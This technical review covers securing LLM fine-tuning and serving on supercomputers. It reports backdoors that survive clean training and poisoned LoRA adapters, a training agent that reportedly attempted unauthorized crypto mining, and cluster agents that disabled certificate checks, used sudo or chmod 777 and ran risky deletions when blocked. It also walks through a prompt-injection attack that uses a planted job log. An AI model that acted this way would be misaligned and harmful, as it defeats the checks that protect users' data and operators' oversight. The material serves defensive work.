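| Model size (parameters) | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning | Hardened backdoor, after both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 | 22 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 | 76 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 | 36 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the ordinary backdoor, but reinforcement learning barely reduced what remained. Even a low success rate is dangerous if an agent encounters the trigger often. If the attack has a 7% chance of working each time, the attacker has a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent encounters.

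The last column shows what happens when the attacker prepares the backdoor for later training. A training step of size η moves the weights against the gradient of the clean task, *g<sub>c</sub>*. If *g<sub>b</sub>* is the gradient of the backdoor's own error, the step changes that error by about −η(*g<sub>b</sub>* · *g<sub>c</sub>*). When the two gradients point in opposite directions, the error grows and the backdoor fades. The attacker therefore adjusts the model so that the gradients conflict less. To do this, the attacker needs to know what kind of task the developer will train on, but doesn't need the developer's data.

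These agents were weak. The 7-billion-parameter models ended up solving 9% of a standard set of programming tasks. The largest model solved 33.7% before the researchers added the backdoor and less than 7% afterwards, a drop that would have shown up on an ordinary benchmark. A more careful attacker might avoid such damage, but this experiment doesn't show that it's possible.

Training on an unrelated task doesn't reliably remove a backdoor either. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) describes one that still worked about 40% of the time after the model had learned to sort news articles, a task it did about as accurately as a clean model. It is also hard to predict how long a backdoor will last. Souly and colleagues found that one backdoor faded faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps of clean training. Centres should therefore repeat their behaviour tests after fine-tuning.

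### Adapters with backdoors of their own

An adapter can add a backdoor to a clean base model. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters to detect prompt injection, which is text written to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. The dataset had 546 clean examples. Adding 10 poisoned examples had no effect on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, but adding 15 let through about 31% of attacks that contained the trigger, and adding 25 let through all of them. Accuracy on ordinary inputs stayed at about 96%. With a 7-billion-parameter model, about 15 poisoned examples made the attack work almost every time.

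More clean data would not necessarily help. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 1,000 to 100,000 clean examples, the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the data. An advantage of a small dataset is that somebody can read all of it. Checking 571 examples by hand might take a day, and a group that accepts contributions from several people should probably do it.

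A group that downloads an adapter can't read its training data and has to test the adapter instead. Lelle's trigger was a citation of one internet standard, an RFC. The adapter reacted to almost any mention of an RFC but seldom to similar citations of other standards, so a tester has to guess the right kind of phrase. When the test phrases included something close to the trigger, Lelle's behavioural test caught every poisoned adapter. When they didn't, it still caught 83% to 87% with no false alarms. A method that inspected only the weights worked perfectly on the smaller model and poorly on the 7-billion-parameter one. All these adapters answered a yes-or-no question, and an adapter that writes code or prose would be much harder to test.

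Users also merge adapters to combine their skills. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes research in which a merged adapter kept both its useful skill and its backdoor, and the defences the researchers tried failed. A centre should therefore test the exact combination of base model and adapters that people will use, even if it has already approved each part.

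### How records leak from a fine-tuned model

In a membership inference attack, an attacker who already has a record tries to find out whether a model was trained on it. This can be harmful in itself. For example, if a clinic fine-tuned a model only on its HIV patients' records, learning that a person's record was used reveals their diagnosis.

A simple form of the attack compares how well the base model and the fine-tuned model predict the record. If the fine-tuned model does much better, the record was probably in its training data. Ran and colleagues tested 15 such attacks on LoRA models, with training settings chosen to avoid overfitting. They scored each attack by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random training record above a random record from outside the training data. Guessing would score 0.5. The best attacks on Llama-2 models scored between 0.72 and 0.78, and comparing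 with the base model consistently made attacks stronger.

Publishing an adapter gives an attacker everything needed for this comparison. The adapter's documentation usually names its base model, which anyone can download, so the attacker can run both where the centre cannot see the requests. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (2026) reports that even someone with no records to test can use an adapter to work out the subject area of its training data.

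Extraction goes further and recovers the text itself. Findings differ on how easily this happens with LoRA. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) found LoRA models highly resistant to extraction, even under a loose definition of a match. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that LoRA initially protected sensitive text about as well as a formal privacy method, but less well as training continued.

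Those results assume that nobody has tampered with the base model. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) acted as a malicious model provider and planted a backdoor that makes a model repeat the questions in its later training data. After a developer fine-tuned the model, the researchers recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 questions word for word just by querying it, and 94.9% if they knew how the questions began. None of the defences they tried worked without making the model much worse.

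They trace the problem to a common default setting, which trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. Training on the answers alone should therefore weaken the attack. This could be an easy gain for a hospital, because the question often contains the patient's notes and the answer may be just a diagnosis.

### A model tuned on hospital notes

Li, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization in Large Language Models in Medicine*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 inpatient records from the Yale New Haven Health System. The model's first suggested diagnosis was correct in 54.8% of test cases, up from 48.6%. The researchers left identifying details in the records to see how many the model would repeat. In 10,000 outputs, it reproduced 3,192 of them: 2,212 dates or ages, 901 names and 79 locations.

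The researchers prompted the fine-tuned model with the beginning of each record. It reproduced a run of 30 tokens from the record in 2.3% of cases when given 50 tokens, and in 28% when given 500. The original model did so in 7% of cases when given 500 tokens, presumably because medical notes contain many stock phrases. The 2.3% figure is probably the better guide to what an outsider could get, since few outsiders have the first page of a patient's record.

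Suppose the hospital now wants to share this model. Deduplicating the training data would remove repeated boilerplate and copied notes, which models memorise easily, but it wouldn't have solved the problem at Yale, where the records were already unique.

Removing identifiers would help more. Software recognised all 3,192 of those details in the outputs, so it could probably have removed most of them from the records before training. But when the researchers read 200 outputs that overlapped noticeably with the records, they found 30 identifiers that the software missed, 23 of them the patient's gender. They also found 98 other sensitive details, such as substance use and family relationships. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) notes that attackers can often reconstruct removed details from the surrounding text.

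Stopping training early is only a partial remedy for memorisation. In a related model, it rose substantially by the third or fourth pass through the data, while accuracy kept improving until the seventh.

Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee. For any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results, a private training method *M* satisfies

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*<sup>ε</sup> Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ

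A small ε means that adding or removing one record barely changes the result, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure. The usual method limits how much each record can contribute to a training step, then adds random noise.

Training with this noise takes longer and produces less accurate models. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained models to assign diagnostic codes to hospital discharge summaries. Without differential privacy, the F1 score, an accuracy measure that penalises both missed and wrong codes, was 0.52. With differential privacy, the best score was 0.26 at ε = 2 and 0.33 at ε = 6, where the guarantee is loose because *e*<sup>6</sup> is about 400. Training took 3 hours for the ordinary model, 5 to 10 hours for the method that scored best at ε = 2, and 38 to 49 hours for a different method that scored best at ε = 6.

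In return, the AUC of membership inference fell from 0.565 to about 0.5. This probably understates the benefit, because the attack did not compare the fine-tuned model with its base model, as the stronger attacks in *LoRA-Leak* do. The guarantee covers only a single note, so a patient with several admissions gets less protection.

The two hospital studies set different tasks, so the loss of accuracy in one doesn't carry over directly to the other. But fine-tuning improved the Yale model by only 6.2 percentage points, and a similar loss would cancel that gain. Yale also had fewer than a quarter as many records as the other study, and *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) notes that private fine-tuning generally needs large datasets.

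Controlled release therefore suits this hospital best. The hospital would remove identifiers, keep the model inside the project, and let only staff who may already read the records query the model. The drawback is that other researchers couldn't check the model independently. The hospital would also need strict file permissions, because a cap on outbound traffic can't protect files as small as adapters. Dufour and Duncan's adapters for a 1-billion-parameter model have 530,000 weights. At 16 bits each, that is about a megabyte, which takes less than nine seconds to send at 1 megabit per second.

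### Running code that a model has just written

Reinforcement learning for coding models adds a different problem, because the training system runs commands that the model writes and uses tests to determine the reward. A single project may run thousands of programs that no person has read, written by a model still learning what earns a reward. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) reports that an agent tried to use computing resources without authorisation while an Alibaba-backed team was training it.

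Teams normally run this code in sandboxes, restricted environments that they delete after each attempt. Many sandboxing tools need Docker, a container program whose background service has administrator rights, and supercomputing centres typically forbid it. *ProRL Agent* (2026) instead starts Singularity containers from an ordinary Slurm job, without those rights. It can optionally block a container's network access. A centre should block access by default, since the code could otherwise contact other users' services as well as the internet.

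The controls have to run where the model can't change them. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), a separate program that the agent can't modify enforces the network rules, and each attempt gets a new sandbox. The sandbox already contains whatever the tests need, so cutting off the network doesn't break them. *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026) separates the sandboxes from the GPU training jobs. On a shared machine, this also means that code escaping its sandbox doesn't land on a node that holds the model's weights.

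An ordinary container still shares the host's kernel. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes first using gVisor, which itself handles most of the requests a program makes to the kernel. It then describes switching some tasks to Kata Containers, which give each sandbox a small virtual machine with its own kernel and behave more like normal Linux. Few batch systems let users start virtual machines, so a centre would probably need to set aside some nodes for this. Starting thousands of sandboxes also takes time, during which expensive GPUs may sit idle.

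Whichever kind of sandbox a centre chooses, it should contain no login keys, project directories or means of submitting Slurm jobs. The training program needs only the test results and a record of what the model did, so the centre can limit the sandbox's output to those.

### Closed environments for sensitive data

Hospitals and public agencies often require researchers to work inside a trusted research environment, which controls who can see the data and what may leave. Watson and colleagues tested FRIDGE, a system for sensitive research, on the Isambard-AI supercomputer. It lets researchers stay in their own institution's environment and send jobs to an isolated cluster on the supercomputer. The jobs use approved container images and encrypted storage, and each job gets its own partition of the interconnect. The team tried to eavesdrop on two containers from a third and failed.

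FRIDGE still has a serious weakness because jobs that use the fast interconnect need files from the host and so run with broad privileges. The team acknowledges that these privileges undermine the isolation. Storage is also limited to the disks in the cluster's own nodes. The design works as a demonstration, but a hospital should want the jobs' privileges reduced before it sends patient records.

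CSCS plans to separate itself further from the data. Conciatore and colleagues describe closed environments in which each institution would get its own cluster and network, hold its own encryption keys and run all its own software. CSCS calls these environments air-gapped, although encrypted traffic can enter and leave. As of April 2026, the environments were still awaiting outside assessment and certification.

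Under this arrangement, unlike with the one-click service, CSCS would no longer see the data, but it also couldn't check the institution's models or notice that a library was out of date. A hospital without experienced administrators might end up with better privacy but worse security. CSCS hopes to reduce this problem by giving institutions the same tested software it uses for its own services.

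Holding the encryption keys doesn't protect data while a job is using it, so without confidential computing the institution still has to trust the people at CSCS who control the nodes.

In closed environments, reviewers usually check results before release. A reviewer can spot a table row that describes only one patient, but can't find a patient's data by reading an adapter's weights. The reviewer should therefore treat an adapter as a copy of the records it was trained on until the project team has tested it for membership inference and extraction, and should refuse to release it if the team can't show what it would reveal.

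## Serving models from the cluster

Querying a finished model requires an inference server that keeps running. Batch systems end every job after a set time, and most centres deliberately block outside access to their compute nodes, so whoever runs the server has to work around both restrictions.

### Time limits and closed networks

A model server has to be running before a request arrives, because loading the weights into GPU memory makes starting one on demand too slow, even on an idle machine. Doosthosseini, Decker and colleagues (2024) report in *Chat AI* that loading takes up to ten minutes for larger models at GWDG, a computing centre in Göttingen that serves the university and the Max Planck Society. At Sandia, Beltre and colleagues found that starting a server for a large model can take 30 minutes or more.

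A centre therefore has to keep servers loaded and waiting, with GPUs that sit idle when no requests arrive. Batch centres often keep more than 95% of their capacity busy and use that figure to justify the machine's cost to funders. Reuther, Arndt and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive and Urgent HPC*, report that centres can usually accommodate most interactive users with less than 10% of their nodes, though operators still debate whether that is enough.

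The network is the other obstacle, because many centres allow access only through SSH, the standard remote-login protocol, and only to login nodes. A university-wide chatbot needs a path from a web page to a GPU, which also gives an attacker who takes over the web server a path towards the research data. Many of the chatbot's users also have no account on the cluster. Slurm records a single owner for the job that runs the model, so another program has to control who may use the model and how much.

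### How four centres do it

| Centre | Where the server runs | Who can reach it | Whose account it runs under |
|---|---|---|---|
| GWDG | In Slurm jobs that a script keeps replacing | People with an academic sign-on or an API key, through a gateway | A service account that belongs to no individual |
| CSCS | On about a dozen of more than 2,500 nodes, under Kubernetes | Holders of an API key, through a gateway | Administrators deploy the shared models; projects deploy their own in separate areas |
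| Sandia | In a user's own job, or under Kubernetes | The user, through an SSH tunnel, or a wider group through a proxy | With Apptainer, the user who started it |
| Isambard-AI | On nodes held back from Slurm, under Kubernetes | The researchers it serves, through one address per model | A Kubernetes container, separate from Slurm users' jobs |

GWDG keeps its web server outside the cluster. The web server checks the user's login and passes the request over an SSH connection to a service node. A script there looks up which compute node has the requested model and forwards the request. The SSH key on the web server can start only that script, so an attacker who steals the key gets no command line on the cluster unless the script mishandles a crafted request. The attacker could still read messages as they pass through the web server, but GWDG stores no conversations there. This setup adds about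 23 milliseconds to each request.

A second script runs every few seconds and submits jobs for any models that should be available but aren't running. GWDG also built a Kubernetes platform but chose the Slurm design for production. Reuther and colleagues, some of whom work at GWDG, explain that the Kubernetes version needed more administrative expertise and that its network layers slowed it down.

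CSCS made the opposite choice. Conciatore and colleagues describe services that depend on resubmitted jobs as brittle. The centre's Kubernetes nodes make up about 0.5% of the machine. Requests go through LiteLLM, which checks each caller's key, budget and request rate. Since attackers compromised LiteLLM twice in 2026, a centre that uses it as a gateway should pin its version as carefully as any other package's.

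At Sandia, users start servers themselves. If only the user needs the model, an SSH tunnel connects her own computer to the compute node. For a group, an operator reconfigures a compute node so that people can reach it from outside, and a proxy forwards traffic to it. The user can then replace the service without asking anyone. But because the server runs under her account, a flaw in it exposes any of her files that the container can reach.

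The interconnect partitions that separate jobs on Isambard-AI also separate its model services. Watson and colleagues found that this limits how many services a node can hold, because each isolated container uses up one of only three hardware pools available to users on each network card.

A centre can also reuse an existing login system. The Argonne Leadership Computing Facility in the United States documents a gateway that accepts a token from Globus, a sign-on and file-transfer service for researchers. The gateway then reaches the model through the job scheduler. ACCESS, a US programme for shared research computing, lists a framework that restricts each shared model to chosen Unix groups.

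### An open port on a compute node

The simplest failure occurs when a user starts an inference server in an ordinary job and sets it to accept connections from other machines, but the server doesn't require authentication. This can happen even if the software has no flaws.

NCI Frederick's *Using Ollama as an LLM endpoint on FRCE*, a guide for users of a US National Cancer Institute cluster, contains a job script of this kind. The script starts Ollama, a program for running models, on the node's network address and writes a file of connection details in which the API key is "not-needed". NCI Frederick points out that this value is not authentication and that computers outside the cluster can't reach the server. Other users' jobs run inside the cluster, though, so they can presumably query the model unless a firewall stops them.

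Duke University's *Running an LLM server on DCC with Ollama* describes a similar server that accepts requests from any other node. Its example client makes the server download a model if it's missing. A stranger could do the same and fill the owner's storage. The NCI script avoids this by using a shared, read-only model directory. But it handles one request at a time, so a stranger's long request would keep the owner waiting.

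Someone who can only send prompts to another user's model server doesn't get access to the owner's files. But their prompts use GPU time that Slurm charges to the owner, and if the server has a flaw that lets them run code, that code runs under the owner's account.

vLLM can require a key, and Duke University's *Running Inference on Local LLMs with a vLLM Server* shows users how to set one. Guides need care here too. Virginia Tech's public instructions include an example key, so a user who copies the script unchanged has a key that anyone can look up. It is safer for the script to generate a random key for each job and keep it in a private file, not on the command line. vLLM's documentation also warns that the key protects only web addresses beginning with /v1, while some other addresses on the same server can run the model without it. A per-user firewall, like the one for training ports,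 covers them all.

### Flaws in the serving software

A large model may need several GPUs or nodes, each with its own worker process, and the workers constantly exchange messages. In several serving programs, the receiving worker accepted messages from anyone who could connect and unpacked them with pickle, which can run code hidden in a message.

Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* explains how this mistake spread. Oligo found it in Meta's Llama Stack in 2024, then found nearly identical code in vLLM, SGLang, NVIDIA's TensorRT-LLM and Modular's Max Server. Developers had copied files between projects, sometimes line for line. The vulnerable file in SGLang begins with a comment saying it was adapted from vLLM.

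Meta and Modular fixed the flaw by switching to formats that hold only data, and NVIDIA added a check that the sender knows a secret key. vLLM had already made a newer engine the default, but its maintainers did not fix the old one, so anyone who switched back to it was still exposed. When The Hacker News (2025) covered the findings that November, SGLang's fixes were incomplete and Microsoft's research system Sarathi-Serve had none.

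Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, also found thousands of open sockets of the same general type on the internet, and some clearly belonged to inference servers. In a supercomputing centre, the attacker is more likely to be another user whose job can reach the worker's port.

Public vulnerability records describe three other serious flaws in vLLM:

- **CVE-2025-32444**, rated 10 out of 10, was another case of pickle over an open socket, this time in an optional component that moves cached data between servers. Version 0.8.5 fixed it.
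- **CVE-2025-62164**, rated 8.8, affected a feature that lets a client send a prompt as numbers instead of text. vLLM didn't check these numbers properly, so a crafted prompt could overwrite memory, crash the server and possibly run code. Version 0.11.1 fixed it.
- **CVE-2026-22778**, rated 9.8, affected servers for models that accept images and video. A broken image produced an error message that revealed a memory address, which helped an attacker exploit a second flaw in a video decoder and run code. Version 0.14.1 fixed it.

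Closing internal ports blocks the first of these attacks. The other two use ordinary requests, which a gateway would pass on from anyone with a valid login. To limit those, the centre depends on installing updates promptly and giving the server's account access to little of value.

### How users come to share memory

Inference servers are efficient because they process many people's requests together and reuse work. A typical server does this as follows:

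1. It splits a prompt into tokens and runs them through the model. For each token, the model computes sets of numbers called keys and values, which it needs again for every later token. The server keeps them in GPU memory, in the KV cache.
2. The model produces one token of the answer. The server adds that token's keys and values to the cache, and the model produces the next.
3. Every such step requires reading the model's weights from memory, whether for one request or for a hundred. The server therefore advances many users' requests in one step, as a batch. New requests join between steps and finished ones leave.
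4. When a request ends, the server keeps its part of the cache for a while. If another prompt starts with the same tokens, the server reuses the stored numbers and skips that part of the calculation.

Batching requests raises throughput too much to give up. On one of Sandia's four-GPU nodes, Llama 4 Scout produced 103 tokens per second when the server handled one request at a time, and 4,313 when it could handle up to 1,024 at once. Without batching, a centre would need about 42 times as many GPUs for the same output.

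The reuse in step 4 can reveal what other people have asked. An attacker guesses how somebody's prompt begins, sends that text, and measures how long the first token of the answer takes. An unusually quick reply suggests that the server had already processed the same text.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford tested this on commercial services. They sent prompts from one account and matching prompts from another, then compared the response times statistically. In seven providers' services, including OpenAI's, one account could detect what the other had sent. Several providers changed their systems after hearing from the researchers.

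The researchers used their own prompts and didn't recover strangers' conversations. Guessing free text is hard, partly because vLLM by default matches the cache only in whole blocks of 16 tokens. Text that follows a form is easier to guess. If a clinic sends every patient's notes with the same opening and then a diagnosis from a list of 500, an attacker who knows the form can try all 500. Each guess also enters the cache, so repeating a guess proves nothing until the server has discarded it.

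vLLM's maintainers listed this leak as CVE-2025-46570 and rated it low severity. Their remedy is a salt, a secret value attached to each request. The server reuses cached work only between requests with the same salt, so a centre can give each project its own.

### Wrong answers caused by another user's request

A salt doesn't help if the server mixes up its own memory. *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) looks for such errors with GRIEF, a fuzzer, which is a tool that searches for bugs by trying many varied inputs. Its inputs are timed sequences of requests from several clients, including cancellations and dropped connections. GRIEF changes the timing and order, watches for crashes, delays and corrupted answers, then replays anything suspicious. If an answer changes only because two words were almost equally likely,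 it dismisses the difference as rounding.

After eight-hour runs on vLLM and SGLang, the paper reports 15 potential vulnerabilities, of which developers confirmed 10 and two had CVE numbers. In a University of Maryland announcement in July, Brachfeld (2026) gives later totals of 16 vulnerabilities and four CVE numbers, still with 10 confirmed. The paper's breakdown by type covers 13:

| Type of failure | vLLM | SGLang | Confirmed |
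|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted or mixed-up memory | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| One user slows down others | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Crash or freeze | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The researchers tested one memory flaw, CVE-2026-7141, with school maths problems. In one problem the correct answer was 24 + 48 + 15 = 87. When the attacker's request ran at the same time, the model left out the 24 and answered 63 in all ten trials. This did not happen when an ordinary request ran instead. The wrong answers were fluent, and the server reported no error.

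Replacing the attacker's text with two unrelated texts left the corrupted answers identical, bit for bit. This suggests the attacker can damage an answer but can't choose what it becomes. Zhao and colleagues also don't assume an attacker can pick the victim. Brachfeld says one user's private prompt appeared in another user's session in some cases. The evidence for that is weaker than for corrupted answers, because the detailed test didn't find text passing between users.

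Corrupted answers harm research and can go unnoticed. A researcher who uses a model to classify 100,000 abstracts won't read every result, and would probably attribute any errors she found to the model rather than to tampering.

### Requests that exhaust the server

In another of the GRIEF tests, eight clients sent ordinary requests to a vLLM server and usually received a first token within 12.1 milliseconds. A ninth client then repeatedly sent one kind of valid request, one at a time. For the next 47 minutes, only 16 of the other clients' requests got a first token, after a median wait of 18.8 seconds. The server stayed up and reported no errors, and normal speed returned when the ninth client stopped.

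The bottleneck was the CPU loop that decides what the GPU does next, not the GPU itself. The attacker's request created extra work in that loop, and the operating system kept interrupting it. Every user's requests depend on the loop, so fairer scheduling inside the server couldn't have helped. Limiting simultaneous requests wouldn't have helped either, because the attacker needed only one.

The crash that GRIEF found in SGLang involved several LoRA adapters on one base model, a setup that would otherwise suit a centre with many small fine-tuning projects. A sequence of 53 events, made up of individually valid requests, crashed a fresh server in about ten seconds. The log showed mostly normal activity until just before the crash, which would make the cause hard to find.

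Long prompts can exhaust GPU memory even when the software has no bugs. For each token, each of Llama 3.1 70B's 80 layers stores 8 keys and 8 values of 128 numbers each. At two bytes per number, that is 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token, so a prompt of 100,000 tokens takes about 33 gigabytes. GWDG runs this model on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. The compressed weights occupy about 70 of the 160 gigabytes, which leaves room for only two such prompts. When memory runs out, other users' requests have to wait, or the server discards their cached keys and values and computes them again.

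### Retrieval that ignores file permissions

Many groups want a model that answers from their own documents. Retrieval-augmented generation usually starts by splitting the documents into passages and storing each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so the system can find the passages closest in meaning to a question.

File permissions can be lost in the first step. The program that builds this index often runs under a service account that can read every project's documents. The kernel correctly checks that account's permissions, but the resulting index contains passages from every project. A later search returns the closest matches regardless of who is searching. This is the same confused-deputy problem that let HDF5 files expose private data.

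The index also doesn't reflect later changes in access. If a project removes someone from its group, the filesystem blocks their access at once, but an old index may still return the text to them. *ConfusedPilot* (2024) reported a related leak in Microsoft's Copilot, whose retrieval cache could expose secret data.

The safest arrangement is a separate index for each project, stored with the same permissions as the documents. The numbers that represent each passage in the index need as much protection as the text, because John Morris and colleagues (2023) recovered 92% of short passages exactly from such numbers alone. Separate indexes store shared documents more than once, but this usually takes little extra storage. If projects must share an index, the system should record which group may read each passage, search only the passages the user is allowed to see, and check the original file's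 current permissions before giving anything to the model. Checking ten files per question takes very little time and no GPU.

A document the user is allowed to read can still contain instructions aimed at the model, so these checks don't make the passages safe to act on.

### A deployment procedure

1. **Put an authenticated gateway in front.** Every user gets a personal login or key, and the model's port accepts connections only from the gateway. Without that second rule, anyone on the cluster can go around the first. GWDG's gateway records who sent each request, when, and to which model, but not the text. The gateway needs no GPU, only an ordinary server and staff to maintain it. If it fails, all the models behind it become unreachable.

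2. **Use a service account without project files.** The account belongs to no research group and can read only the approved models. If a project wants to serve its own adapter, staff copy the adapter to a read-only directory. The server should also have no outbound traffic except replies to the gateway. Some servers fetch an image or video from a link in the request, and an attacker could use this to reach internal addresses. Users then have to upload such files themselves. This step uses no additional GPU time.

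3. **Separate the projects.** The table shows the choices for ten projects that use a 70-billion-parameter model on two GPUs.

| Arrangement | GPUs | What can still cross between projects |
|---|---|---|
| One server with a shared cache | 2 | Timing leaks, corrupted answers, slowdowns, and any flaw that runs code |
| One server with a salt for each project | 2 | All of these except cache-timing leaks |
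| One server for each project | 20 | Little, if each has its own account and whole GPUs |

Giving each project its own salt takes little extra memory. If all ten projects use the same 2,000-token introduction, the server has to store it ten times, which takes 6.6 gigabytes instead of 0.66. The gateway should add the salt, because a client that could choose its own salt could use another project's.

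Separate servers waste far more GPU time. A project that generates a million tokens a day would need Sandia's four-GPU node for about 2.7 hours, even if the node handled one request at a time, and the GPUs would be idle for the other 89% of the day. Separate servers therefore make sense for projects with patient records or unpublished weights, while other projects share servers. A project that works only in office hours can also stop its server at night and return the GPUs to Slurm, provided the centre clears them each time.

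4. **Set limits on work, not just on requests.** The gateway should cap the length of prompts and answers, the tokens each project may use in a day, and options that multiply the work, such as the number of alternative answers to one request. Beltre and colleagues limited Llama 4 Scout to 65,536 tokens, although it accepts up to 10 million, because their GPUs had too little memory for more. Limits use no additional GPUs and may free some, but people with long documents will need exceptions. The centre could run their requests overnight as batch jobs.

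5. **Patch often, and test before switching.** Staff start a server with the new version, wait for the model to load, send it some traffic, and then stop the old one. For a two-GPU model that loads in ten minutes, the overlap uses about a third of a GPU-hour. Slurm's time limit is an advantage here. If a service's jobs last at most a day and each new job starts from the current approved container image, no server runs an old version for long.

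The test should include questions with known answers, sent first alone and then among many others. Batching can change rounding, so a difference doesn't prove a fault, but an answer that changes from 87 to 63 in every trial needs an explanation. The test takes minutes of GPU time. It can miss a bug triggered only by a rare combination of requests, so projects that can't tolerate a silent error should have their own server.

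## Letting AI agents use the cluster

A researcher whose job has failed can ask an AI agent to find out why. She starts a program such as Claude Code or Codex on a login node and describes the problem. The program sends her request to a language model, which usually runs on the provider's servers. The model replies with one step, such as reading the job's log. The program carries out the step and returns the result, and the model chooses the next one. After a few rounds, the agent may have edited the job script and resubmitted the job. USC CARC's *AI Coding Agents*, a guide for users of the University of Southern California's clusters, describes this loop and warns that it sends file contents, command output and error messages outside the centre.

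An AI agent that runs under a user's account can read any file the user can read and submit any job the user can submit. NERSC, a US supercomputing centre, tells users that agents "have the same permissions that you do". The scientific workflow platform described in *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) deliberately keeps this arrangement. The agent then never has a power that its user lacks, and every job has a responsible owner. But the records don't show whether the user or the agent chose a command.

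### What Harvard measured

*Towards Efficient HPC Systems for Agents* (Zheng, Marthen and colleagues, 2026) studies Harvard's FASRC cluster, which has more than 1,740 compute nodes. Between 7 July and 1 August 2026, 1,611 people submitted about 7.1 million jobs to it.

Agents and people share accounts, so the researchers had to infer who issued each command. Five times a second, they checked the processes running on the login nodes and traced each one back through the processes that had started it. They attributed a command to an agent if this chain included a known agent program, and to a person if they found an interactive terminal and no agent. They excluded everything else.

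Agent users made up 19.5% of the people observed but accounted for 55.8% of submitted jobs, 29.1% of processor time and 42.7% of GPU time. They submitted about five times as many jobs per person as other users. The two groups are different populations, and somebody who already submits thousands of jobs has more reason to adopt an agent, so the gap doesn't show that agents make people five times as active. The paper attributes these jobs to agents in some places and to the people who run the agents in others, so users may have submitted some by hand.

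Harvard's method probably misses some agents too. Duke University's *Access via AI Agents* describes agents that run on a user's own laptop and send commands to the cluster over SSH. No agent program runs on the login node, so the method would either exclude these commands or attribute them to a person.

Zheng and colleagues found that 77.2% of agent users fetched outside material from the login nodes. More users copied code from a hosting site or installed packages (58.1%) than searched the web (15.6%). An agent is therefore more likely to encounter an attacker's instructions in a project's README file or setup script than in a search result. These figures measure exposure, and the paper reports no successful attack.

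### Accidental exposure

An agent can weaken a centre's security even when no attacker is involved. When an error blocked their work, some of Harvard's agents removed the safeguard that caused it. They turned off certificate checks, piped downloaded scripts straight into a shell and retried commands with `sudo`, which requests administrator rights. They also used `chmod 777`, which gives every account on the system permission to read, change and run a file. The paper gives no counts of these actions, so it can't show how common they were or whether people did the same.

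It does count deletions. Agents ran `rm -f`, which deletes files without a confirmation prompt, about 101 times per user, compared with 18 times for people. Some `rm -rf` commands, which also delete folders and everything in them, took the folder name from a variable. In 3.5% of those cases the variable was empty, which pointed the command at the top of the whole filesystem. Linux's standard version of `rm` blocks deletion of that directory, but it would accept a slightly different command that listed everything inside.

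In three weeks, the researchers also found 127 exposed API keys, the passwords that programs use to reach online services. Other users can see keys in running commands, and keys can also remain in command histories and job logs. The researchers don't report how many of the 127 keys were exposed by agents. In another case, an agent started a server that opened the cluster to the public internet without a password, a more serious version of the open inference ports described in the previous section.

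Ordinary controls limit these mistakes, whether a person or an agent makes them. Hiding users' processes from one another protects keys in running commands, but not keys in shared logs. A firewall that blocks incoming internet connections other than SSH would have kept outsiders from reaching the passwordless server. If administrators own each project's top directory and close it to accounts outside the project, only members can reach the files inside, even those with loose permissions. Researchers then have to ask staff whenever they want to share files with another project.

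None of these controls covers what the agent sends to the model's provider. *Using Agentic AI on the Cluster*, from Harvard's Kempner Institute, tells researchers to use cloud-based agents only with public data unless their school has a contract with the provider. A centre that serves its own models can let agents use those instead, if the models are good enough for the work.

### A poisoned log

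A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as a single stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. Prompt injection exploits this. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (Li, 2026) describes what it can do on a supercomputer. Li's term "hijacked authorized agent" refers to an agent that goes outside its assigned task because of something it reads, even though the account's permissions allow every action it takes.

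In Li's example, a user asks an agent to find out why a job in project A failed. She also belongs to project B. Somebody has planted instructions in the job's log, and they lead the agent to read project B's files or start an unrelated job. Suppose the instructions tell it to do both and then leave a copy of the files where the attacker can find them:

1. The agent opens a file in project B. The kernel checks the user's groups, finds project B among them and allows it.
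2. The agent submits a job. The scheduler checks that the account may use those nodes and has computing hours left, and accepts it.
3. The agent copies the file to a shared scratch directory. The kernel checks that the account may write there and allows it.

Every check works correctly, but the checks cover only what the account is allowed to do, and no part of the system has a record of what the user asked the agent to do. This is the same confused-deputy problem that let HDF5 files expose private data, except that here an ordinary sentence can misdirect the program.

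The attacker needs only a way to get text in front of the agent, not a password or administrator rights. A program that fails on a bad input file often prints part of that file in its error message, so a sentence planted in a dataset can end up in a log. Li also lists result files, README files, descriptions of software tools, shared scratch space and messages from other agents as possible routes. Text can sit on shared storage for weeks before an agent reads it. The agent can't ignore logs, because it needs the evidence in them to repair the job.

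### How often injection works

Li plans a benchmark, TaskBound, but does not measure attack rates. Later work has not measured them on real clusters either. In November, *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested four attacks designed for a cluster, including instructions hidden in shared files and in a shared node's temporary directory. It used scripted attacks to test a monitoring system, so the results show whether defenders would notice a hijacked agent, but not how often a real model would follow the attacker's instructions.

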